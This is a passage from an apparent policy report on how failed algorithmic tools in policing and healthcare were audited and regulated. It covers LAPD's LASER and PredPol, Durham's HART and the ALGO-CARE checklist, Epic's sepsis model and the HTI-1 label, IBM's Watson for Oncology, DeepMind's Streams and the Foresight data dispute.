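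PredPol lasted another year. Moore announced changes to it seven months after the audit, Government Technology reported, and dropped it in April 2020, blaming the pandemic's effect on the city's budget. He also cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The company had been supplying the software free in 2019, so that arrangement may have been about to end. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was community organising. The audit clearly helped to end LASER, but its part in ending PredPol is harder to establish, though an agency short of money will more readily cut a tool that it cannot show to be effective.

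The same month, the department launched Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. The LAPD's guidebook (2021) presents it as a way to build trust and lasting relationships with residents. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing*, a critics' guide, describes it as LASER "renamed and reorganized", with police still collecting data on places and people to decide where to go. Any force that plans patrols from crime maps will somewhat resemble LASER. The critics' account is good evidence that the general approach survived, but weaker evidence that the scoring of individuals did.

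The findings in Los Angeles did not remove PredPol from the market. About 38 cities were using it in 2021. According to the digital rights group EFF, SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, was reportedly buying PredPol's maker, which had renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking had already acquired HunchLab, the other main predictive policing product, in 2018.

### The approval rule of 2022

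In August 2022 the commission adopted a general rule on police technology. Under LAPD's *Acquisition and Annual Reporting of Certain Information Systems and Technologies* (2022), the department may not buy or use a new system that affects people's rights until the commission has approved it at a public meeting. Staff must first describe the data the system collects, its risks to civil rights, its cost, its track record and the alternatives. Every year the department must also report how often it used each system, how well the system worked and whether officers followed the policy.

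This resembles two of the Inspector General's 2019 recommendations, which were to provide regular figures on use and results and to consult the commission before adopting new tools. But the order does not mention the audit, and the department already had similar rules for drones and facial recognition, according to *Police Commission Sets New Rules for LAPD's Use of Surveillance Tech*, a *Los Angeles Times* report. The audit probably contributed to the rule without being its main cause.

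The order gives the Inspector General no role, so the department evaluates its own technology. The order also applies only to systems that can access non-public places or information, or that combine public information in ways that reveal a lot about individuals. PredPol's forecasts contained nothing about individuals, so the department could argue that the order doesn't cover a similar product.

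Licence plate readers, the cameras that record passing cars, are one test of the new arrangement. The department's annual technology report, presented in June 2025, emphasised how useful the readers were to investigators. A year later, *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that the department had no written agreement on how Flock, one of its three suppliers, should protect data collected by another supplier's cameras. California's state auditor had told the department in 2020 to put such safeguards into its contracts. The department also did not fully record what officers did after an alert, much the same weakness that had made LASER and PredPol impossible to evaluate.

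The Inspector General began this review in response to public concern, particularly about data reaching federal immigration agencies, rather than under a standing duty. The day after the report, the department announced that it had stopped working with Flock, and three days later the commission approved a suspension of Flock's cameras, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The timing suggests that the review mattered, although the department's main agreement with Flock had also expired in June.

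The Inspector General had recommended signing no new contracts until the public had been heard and the department had reassessed its suppliers. *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that the commission had approved another plate-reader contract by early October. The city council can veto the commission's decisions, but only with ten of its 15 votes. On 27 October it voted 9–6 against a pilot with the supplier Axon, one vote short of a veto (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

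Los Angeles therefore has a binding approval rule and an inspector who can find faults that the department's own reports may miss. But the inspector's office existed before the predictive policing dispute, and it still examines new tools only when it chooses to or when the commission asks. Requiring the inspector to audit each system a year after its approval would connect the approval rule to the inspector's work.

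### How HART sorted people in custody

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) predicted whether people the force had arrested would reoffend. Statisticians at the University of Cambridge built it with the force, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) describe the tool and its first results in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*.

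HART used 34 predictors, most of them about a person's criminal history, to forecast whether that person would offend again within two years. High risk meant a new serious offence, moderate risk a less serious one, and low risk no new offence. The model was a large collection of decision trees. Each tree used the predictors to sort the person into one of the three categories, and the category that most trees reached became the forecast.

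People at moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that tried to prevent reoffending without taking them to court. Someone wrongly forecast as high risk could therefore lose the chance to avoid prosecution, although a custody officer made the final decision.

A validation study in 2016 tested HART on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, which the statisticians had not used to build it. Overall accuracy was 62.8 percent, down from the 68.5 percent they had estimated when they built it. Among people who went on to a high-risk outcome, accuracy fell from 72.6 to 52.7 percent, so HART missed almost half of the people it was most important to identify. Two of the four researchers who published these figures worked for the force or the university that had built the tool, which makes their openness more impressive.

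The force also asked custody officers to make their own forecasts, which Los Angeles never did with LASER. The officers' forecasts matched the model's only 55.5 percent of the time. Officers avoided the extremes and put 61.4 percent of people at moderate risk. The plan was to check later which forecasts had been right more often. This comparison matters most, because a tool that advises officers is useful only if it gives them information they don't already have.

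HART's predictors also included the suspect's postcode. Critics objected that this could penalise people for living in poor or heavily policed areas, where more police attention leads to more arrests and then to higher risk forecasts. Researchers later raised a similar objection to OxRec, the Dutch probation tool. Removing the postcode would not have solved the whole problem, because a suspect's arrest history also partly reflects where police patrol. Durham stopped using HART in 2020. Its published accuracy was modest, but its effects on the people it scored are much less clear, so it is a borderline case of a failed deployment.

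### The ALGO-CARE checklist

Oswald and colleagues based ALGO-CARE on their experience with HART. Each letter stands for a group of questions that a police force should answer about a tool.

| Item | Main questions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer still make the decision? |
| Lawful | What policing purpose justifies the tool, and is the intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate? |
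| Granularity | Are the data good enough, and the categories fine enough, to avoid crude or biased grouping? |
| Ownership | Who owns the algorithm and data, and can the force inspect and change the code? |
| Challengeable | How will audits find bias, and how will people learn that the tool was used on them? |
| Accuracy | Can the force check accuracy regularly, and are the consequences of errors acceptable? |
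| Responsible | Is the tool fair, transparent and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can the force explain the effect of each factor, with an expert if necessary? |

These are good questions, and several would have exposed weaknesses in the Los Angeles programs. PredPol's two sets of patrol records would have made the questions about accuracy hard to answer, and for much of the time LASER ran, people had no reliable way to learn that they were on a list.

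The checklist was less useful for reaching decisions. HART had more than 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues concede that outsiders would need a huge amount of time to understand them all, even if the force published them. It is unclear whether such a model passes the last item. A force could also look at the 52.7 percent figure and judge the errors acceptable. None of the eight items specifies who should read the answers or what should happen after a bad one.

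### From a checklist to national rules

The ALGO-CARE checklist spread beyond Durham. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, recommended that they use it. In 2023 the council adopted a covenant on AI whose principles, such as lawfulness, explainability and accountability, overlap heavily with those in the checklist.

Neither the covenant nor the checklist is law. Chief constables have endorsed the covenant, but it has no penalties for a force that ignores it. The rules that bind forces are mainly in data protection, human rights and equality law, and they do not depend on the checklist.

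In 2026 the government planned a national centre for police AI and a registry of the tools that forces use. A registry could make up for the checklist's main weakness by letting outsiders read a force's answers. The Dutch register shows that publishing answers achieves little if nobody checks them. The registry would be much stronger if forces had to complete an entry before using a tool and the centre could reject the entry.

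### Whether a checklist lasts longer than an audit

ALGO-CARE has remained more useful than the Los Angeles audit since the systems they addressed ended. It refers to no particular product, so it still applied after HART ended. Most of the Inspector General's recommendations were about two programmes that had both ended within 13 months.

But the audit found things that a checklist probably would have missed, because a checklist depends on what the force knows about its own system, and the Los Angeles police knew surprisingly little about theirs. LASER's managers could have truthfully described their written points system on a form, but someone had to visit police stations and read the database to discover that some areas ignored the points and that there were police car parks inside the patrol zones.

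The 2022 approval rule draws on both and in some ways improves on them. Like ALGO-CARE, it has a list of questions, but the department must submit its answers to a body that can refuse approval. The commissioners still need the auditors, because if they read only the department's paperwork, they will rarely learn of faults the department has missed.

### Do such rules help the next tool in?

Some campaigners, abolitionists who want police to give up these technologies rather than use them under better rules, think all of this makes matters worse. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued in its *Weekly Update* (2022) that the new order would help the department expand its surveillance while giving it "political cover". Khan told the *Los Angeles Times* that earlier policies had made police practices look legitimate without stopping abuse. Mohammad Tajsar, a lawyer at the ACLU's Southern California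 branch, said his organisation had once supported civilian boards to oversee police technology but had changed its mind. He thought the tools were too invasive, and this department too problematic, for any rules to limit the danger.

ALGO-CARE gives this argument some support, because it was written partly "to permit the use of unproven algorithms" under controlled and time-limited conditions. A police force that has completed a respected checklist can also defend a weak tool more easily than one that has done nothing.

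The reformers reply that police will acquire new technology anyway, and that the public is better off hearing about it first. Moore called the Los Angeles safeguards among the strongest in the country, and commissioner Eileen Decker was confident that they would ensure continued oversight. Secrecy had not protected the public, since officers had used facial recognition thousands of times while the department denied it. Oswald and colleagues also want to keep algorithms out of some decisions, such as those that affect the right to life or the basics of a fair trial.

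The abolitionists are right that approval can become a formality, and the new plate-reader contract, signed so soon after the Inspector General's warning, will not reassure them. The best test would be how often the commission rejects a proposal or makes the department change it, a figure the annual technology report could easily include. But the history of LASER supports the reformers. Campaigners opposed it at a public meeting in July 2018, and the commission ordered the audit three weeks later. In *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, the coalition credits its own organising with ending both programmes, and that pressure was probably essential. It worked faster on LASER once an official inspector confirmed that the department was not following its own rules.

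## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

The Los Angeles audit depended on an inspector with the right to look inside police databases. No inspector had a comparable right when hundreds of American hospitals began using software to predict sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the software on patients at their own hospital, and it did much worse than its maker had reported.

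Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* attributes about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States to sepsis, and links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are also common in less serious illnesses. A program that identified sepsis a few hours sooner could save many lives.

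### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which used those records to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, updated every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplied each piece of information about the patient by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the total into a risk.

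Epic built and validated the model itself, using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was proprietary, and hospitals adopted it without adequate published tests by outsiders, which no regulator required. Many prediction tools in hospital record systems fall outside device review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

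Adopting the model was also much easier than testing it. The model ran inside software the hospital already had, while a proper test required analysts, months of stored scores and a reliable way to identify past patients who had sepsis.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7 percent.

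The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

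The researchers then looked at what would happen if staff received an alert whenever a score reached 6. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations. It raised no alert for 83 percent of the patients without sepsis. For 1,000 typical patients, these rates give roughly the following results.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
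|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would respond to 181 alerts to find 23 patients with sepsis, or about one patient for every eight alerts. The absence of an alert was hardly more informative, since it would lower a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis only from 7 percent to about 6 percent.

Even correct alerts often added no new information, because doctors were already treating the patient. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7 percent) who had not received timely antibiotics. An early warning is meant to help these patients, so this figure is arguably more damaging than the AUC.

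The study covered only one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan's result therefore does not prove that the model was failing everywhere, but a hospital could not know how well the model worked on its own patients without testing it on them.

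### Epic's objections

Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which hospitals assign to claim payment. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not useful to hospitals or patients. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), which reproduces the university's press release, quotes these comments.

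The researchers had the better case. An early warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have recognised the illness, so a fair test has to establish when sepsis began. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but it is a poor guide to the hour it started.

Epic also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and that they had chosen a low threshold for alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. It would not have improved the AUC, which takes account of every possible threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, but it implies that hospitals should not have relied on Epic's own validation figures without further work.

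### A better model with the same need for testing

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Its training used a clinical definition of sepsis, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage, instead of billing codes.

The revision also addressed the first version's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for repeating the doctor's suspicion.

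*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of the second version. It covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, all of which had trained the model on their own data before using it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which the hospitals kept running silently. The new version was better at every hospital and every threshold. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical study of 2021, which makes their favourable comparison more convincing.

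To compare the hospitals fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could have caught. The last column in the table below is therefore the informative one. The figures are calculated from the published rates, with false alarms rounded to the nearest ten.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
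| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

Michigan now gets about as many false alarms per 1,000 patients as in the first study, but catches 60 percent of sepsis cases instead of 33 percent. The two studies covered different patients and used different definitions, so this is only a rough comparison. Even at the hospital with the best results, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis.

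The table also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if there was no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. They then had to exclude patients who had already met the definition of sepsis by that point. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the cases, so the model flagged only about 42 of every 100 sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff did not need an alert, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60 percent of all its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer.

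The number of alerts is another problem, because the model rescores patients throughout their stay. Staff who responded to every high score would have to check 24 to 69 scores for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts for a set period after the first one, such as eight hours.

However, the alerts now come early enough to be useful. When the model was right, it typically flagged the patient between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The study did not establish whether the alerts improved survival, and accurate alerts help only if busy staff act on them.

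The most useful finding for oversight is that the right threshold varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan needed to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The thresholds differed even though the hospitals had already trained the model locally, so hospitals still need to test a model locally after training it.

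By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, almost three years after its replacement came out. Some may have tested it and found it worked well enough for their patients. But if a published failure reliably led hospitals to act, fewer organisations should still be using it.

### A federal label for prediction tools

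When the Michigan study came out in 2021, Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software. In April 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, proposed a rule that would provide some of that oversight. ONC issued the final version, known as HTI-1, late that year.

The office certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the major companies have a strong reason to seek it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HTI-1 as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems.

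Under the rule, a company that offered a prediction tool in certified software had to disclose 31 "source attributes". They covered:

- who had built the tool and who had paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it was meant for, and its known risks and limits
- the data it had learned from
- how the company had validated it and how well it performed
- how the company would maintain and monitor it.

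The company had to make this information available to the software's users. It also had to let a limited group of them, such as a hospital's own specialists, add to or revise the attributes, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The public was not guaranteed access to the attributes, but companies had to publish information about how they managed their tools' risks. The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, and companies had to comply from 31 December, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

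It is unclear how much the sepsis findings influenced the rule. The timing fits, and a requirement to disclose how a company validated its tool addresses the main problem at Michigan. But the rule also called for validation figures by demographic group, which more closely matches research on racial bias. In 2019, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their illness. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) describes HTI-1 as a response to the general spread of automated tools trained on health records. The sepsis study was probably one influence among several, and the case for a label would have been strong without it.

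The label would also have only partly fixed the problem at Michigan. The company wrote it, so a label on the first sepsis model would presumably have repeated Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. An expert who read that Epic had done the validation itself might have become suspicious. But someone still had to compare the scores with the patients' outcomes to discover that the real figure at Michigan was 0.63. The Dutch algorithm register has the same weakness, since the organisations that run the systems write the entries.

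### How the label was withdrawn

In December 2025 the same office proposed HTI-5, a rule to cut the requirements for certified software. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the label, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In the final rule, published on 26 October 2026, the office removed only 14 criteria after considering the comments, but it still abolished the label.

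The HTI-5 rule also removes companies' duty to manage the risks of their prediction tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that this ends federal checks on how developers watch for "model drift", the decline in accuracy that can occur when patients or medical practice change. The changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, so the label will have lasted almost exactly two years.

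The office's main reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination.

The observation about clinicians is probably correct, but it is a weak reason to abolish the label. Some commenters on the proposal pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. They have time to read about training data that a nurse on a night shift does not. The office could have dropped the requirement to show clinicians the information but still made companies give it to hospitals. A large majority of the commenters opposed the removal.

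The cost argument is hard to assess because the $1.55 billion the health department expects to save is for the whole rule, and much of it may come from the other criteria.

The last argument is the least convincing. Because the FDA does not review many of these tools, Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal minimum standard left for them. But that rule does not guarantee accuracy. A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every racial group could be nondiscriminatory and still be of little use.

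In place of the label, a hospital can demand the same information in its contract with the vendor, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Medicare's experience suggests that a determined customer can achieve a lot. In six states, it is piloting WISeR, a scheme in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them.

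Those figures exist because someone recorded both the AI's answer and the final decision. A hospital could do the same with its sepsis alerts, but Medicare has far more bargaining power than a small hospital negotiating with the company that runs its whole record system. Medicare also kept quiet about the demands, and the public learned of them only because a digital rights group sued for the records.

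### Which hospitals test their tools

With the label gone, patients will depend more on whether hospitals test these tools themselves. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65 percent of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that provides the hospital's record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

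Hospitals gave those answers before HTI-1 took effect, so the label cannot have caused the testing. This is mildly encouraging, because a practice that began without the rule may well continue after it. The office's analysis of the following year's survey reported higher rates of testing. But hospitals described their own conduct in both surveys, and a hospital could say it had tested a model after a much less thorough check than Michigan's. Wong and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them internally.

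Nong and colleagues also found that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems, or built their own models. Patients at other hospitals need this testing more. A hospital with few analysts is more likely to use a bought model unchanged, and its patients may differ most from those at the big academic centres where researchers publish their tests.

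The gap is avoidable. MetroHealth, one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, is a safety-net hospital, meaning it serves many patients who cannot easily pay. Its researchers did the same analysis as the others, including a comparison of the model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Each site ran the analysis separately, and the team combined the results without sharing patient data. A group of small hospitals could work the same way, with one team of analysts writing the test for all of them.

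### A habit without a rule

The most solid result of the sepsis affair is a better product. About a year and a half after the Michigan study, Epic changed the features that outside researchers had criticised, and hundreds of hospitals now use the improved version. Nobody has shown that the criticism caused the redesign, but it probably played a part.

The federal rule will be gone by the end of the year, leaving local testing as the main form of oversight. Local testing works by the most important standard, which is whether it finds faults. It exposed the weakness of the first model, and when researchers tested the second locally, they found that a threshold that was safe at one hospital could be dangerous at another. Few of the Dutch or Australian reforms have such a direct record of finding faults.

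This testing is only a professional habit, however, and it varies between hospitals. No federal rule requires a hospital to test a sepsis model before using it, to repeat the test after an update or to publish a bad result. Medicare could fill much of this gap with a modest requirement that every hospital using a sepsis model report once a year how many cases the model caught, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Vendors could build that report into the record software, which already holds most of the data, so that small hospitals would need far fewer analysts of their own.

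## Watson for Oncology and the Streams app

Epic eventually replaced its sepsis model with a better one, but IBM dropped its cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, and Google dropped its kidney alert app, Streams. No regulator ordered them to. A company that leaves a market has little reason to explain what went wrong, so what these products left behind depended largely on whether anyone else had the power to demand an explanation.

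### How Watson for Oncology learned to recommend treatments

Doctors entered a cancer patient's details into Watson for Oncology, which returned a list of treatments, sorted by how strongly it recommended them, with supporting articles. IBM developed the software with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. By 2018 it covered 13 cancers, and IBM counted 230 hospitals as users, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

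IBM said Watson for Oncology's recommendations drew on data from real patients, but internal IBM documents that the medical news site STAT obtained in 2018 contradicted this. IBM engineers and the New York doctors had trained the software on a few hypothetical cases and a few specialists' preferences, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

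A doctor who invents a case to illustrate a decision will usually keep it simple, while real patients often have a second illness or have already tried the standard drug. Software trained on invented cases could learn the doctors' opinions perfectly and still give bad advice about a patient unlike any in those cases. Invented cases also contain no information about which treatments kept people alive.

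Healthcare Dive reported that the documents were slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented in the summer of 2017. They included "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had found. In the best-known example, the software suggested bevacizumab, a drug that can cause serious bleeding, for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this came from a test and did not involve a real patient. Fortune (2018) reported that the bad advice had harmed nobody, and that IBM disputed STAT's account as inaccurate and out of date.

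IBM's internal checks found faults. But KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* notes that the company was promoting the product to hospitals around the world at the time. The public learned of the slides from a journalist a year later.

### What the Texas auditors examined

The only substantial public audit of a Watson cancer project covered a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor. IBM and MD Anderson Cancer Center, a University of Texas hospital in Houston, announced it in October 2013. It was supposed to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016. By then it had cost more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's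 Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*.

The university system's auditors found that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules, as The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported. In what they called a "special review of procurement procedures", they did not assess whether Watson gave good medical advice, so their report could not help oncologists elsewhere decide whether to trust it.

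Even this scrutiny depended on MD Anderson being a public institution, subject to purchasing rules and audits. A private hospital could have lost the same money without disclosing it. The University of Texas had auditors to check the contracts, but no outside body was responsible for checking the system's medical advice.

### Who could have regulated Watson

The FDA, which regulates medical devices, including some software, was the most likely candidate to oversee Watson. In December 2016, Congress removed the agency's device authority over certain software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves and need not rely mainly on the software. Watson displayed supporting articles, so IBM could argue that it qualified for this exemption. The argument had a weak point, because a doctor cannot learn from an article supporting a drug why the software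 chose that drug for a particular patient. There is no public sign that the FDA ever tested this argument.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, could have asked about IBM's claim to have used real patient data, but it does not appear to have done so either.

IBM later stopped offering Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM does not seem to have published a post-mortem or the cases in which the software gave unsafe advice, and no American rule is clearly a response to the episode.

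That leaves mostly press coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, has an entry for Watson that lists some of these articles. The entry also contains an allegation that the system harmed cancer patients, which conflicts with Fortune's report. Outsiders cannot resolve the conflict without the cases. Even a small, anonymized set of them would have let hospitals check whether a later cancer tool made the same mistakes.

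### Streams and the national kidney formula

Streams left a much fuller public record than Watson for Oncology, mainly because it broke a law that a regulator already enforced. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built the app for the Royal Free hospital in London. It alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

The alerts in DeepMind's Streams app used no machine learning. They came from a fixed formula that NHS England had issued to hospitals in 2014. Healthy kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are failing. The formula divides the patient's latest creatinine result by a baseline taken from earlier results, up to a year old. Apart from a few special cases, a ratio of at least 1.5 triggers a stage 1 alert, at least 2 a stage 2 alert and at least 3 a stage 3 alert. For example, a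 patient whose creatinine has risen from 80 to 170 has a ratio of just over 2 and gets a stage 2 alert.

Streams followed fixed rules, as Robodebt did, but its kidney formula was reasonable. The app counts as a failed deployment because of how the hospital supplied the data used to test it.

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free agreed to let Google's British company process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy. The formula needs at most one year of results. The app also showed doctors a patient's medical history, so DeepMind could argue for some older data, but it is hard to see why a test required identifiable records on so many people.

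### What the Information Commissioner required

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. It ruled this way partly because the hospital had not properly told patients it would use their data in the test, according to the ICO's announcement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) counted breaches of at least four of the Act's principles.

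The ICO did not fine the hospital. The law at the time allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and this one probably would not have met that test, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. Instead, the hospital signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an outside audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime. The ICO ruled against only the Royal Free, because the hospital was legally responsible for the records and DeepMind was processing them on its behalf.

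The hospital hired the law firm Linklaters for the audit. In 2018 Linklaters concluded that the Royal Free was using the app lawfully. The audit concentrated on how Streams operated at the time. This was useful to current patients but did less to explain how the original transfer had happened. The ICO said in 2019 that it had no outstanding concerns about the app. The process took two years and cost the hospital little, but the regulator followed it to the end.

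### The panel that DeepMind appointed

DeepMind had already set up its own oversight in 2016, when it appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, to examine its health work and report every year. The panel commissioned a security test of Streams, which found only fairly minor weaknesses. In 2018 it went well beyond the ICO's concerns, warning that DeepMind might gain too much power over the hospitals that relied on it and asking the company to be clearer about its business model.

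In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team into its own health division, and DeepMind's independent review panel ended. DeepMind said that a panel suited to a British company was unlikely to suit a global one. That may have been true, but patients would want independent reviewers to examine a transfer of control to Google.

| | DeepMind's panel | The ICO's undertaking |
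|---|---|---|
| Why it existed | The company chose to have it | The hospital had broken the law |
| What it covered | All of DeepMind's health work | The Royal Free's use of patient data |
| What it produced | Annual reports and a security test | A legal basis, a privacy assessment and an audit |
| When it ended | When Google took over the team | When the ICO was satisfied |

The panel provided real oversight, and in some ways it was the better overseer because it could ask about anything. But nothing protected it from a reorganisation. The hospitals could have protected it by requiring Google, in their contracts, to keep the panel for as long as they used the app.

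Google announced in August 2021 that it was withdrawing Streams. By then Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, was seeking compensation from Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people whose records they had received. He later sued on their behalf for misuse of private information. In England one person can sue for a whole group in this way only if everyone in it has the same interest, so the claim had to rest on what was true of every patient, including someone whose record revealed almost nothing. The High Court dismissed it in May 2023 because not every member of the group had a realistic claim, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024.

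The patients received nothing. The judges did not endorse the transfer, and no court ruled on whether Google or DeepMind had acted properly. Michigan's benefit claimants were in a stronger position because the state had taken money from them and they could prove the loss.

### Foresight and the pandemic records

In 2025, a dispute over a far larger set of patient records tested whether English health bodies had learned from Streams. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training an AI model called Foresight on de-identified data from about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The model works somewhat like a chatbot's language model, but it predicts the next event in a medical history, such as a diagnosis, instead of the next word.

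Family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known it was going into an AI model. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the RCGP (2025) worried that NHS England had gone beyond the purpose GPs had agreed to. The BMA and RCGP's joint committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO.

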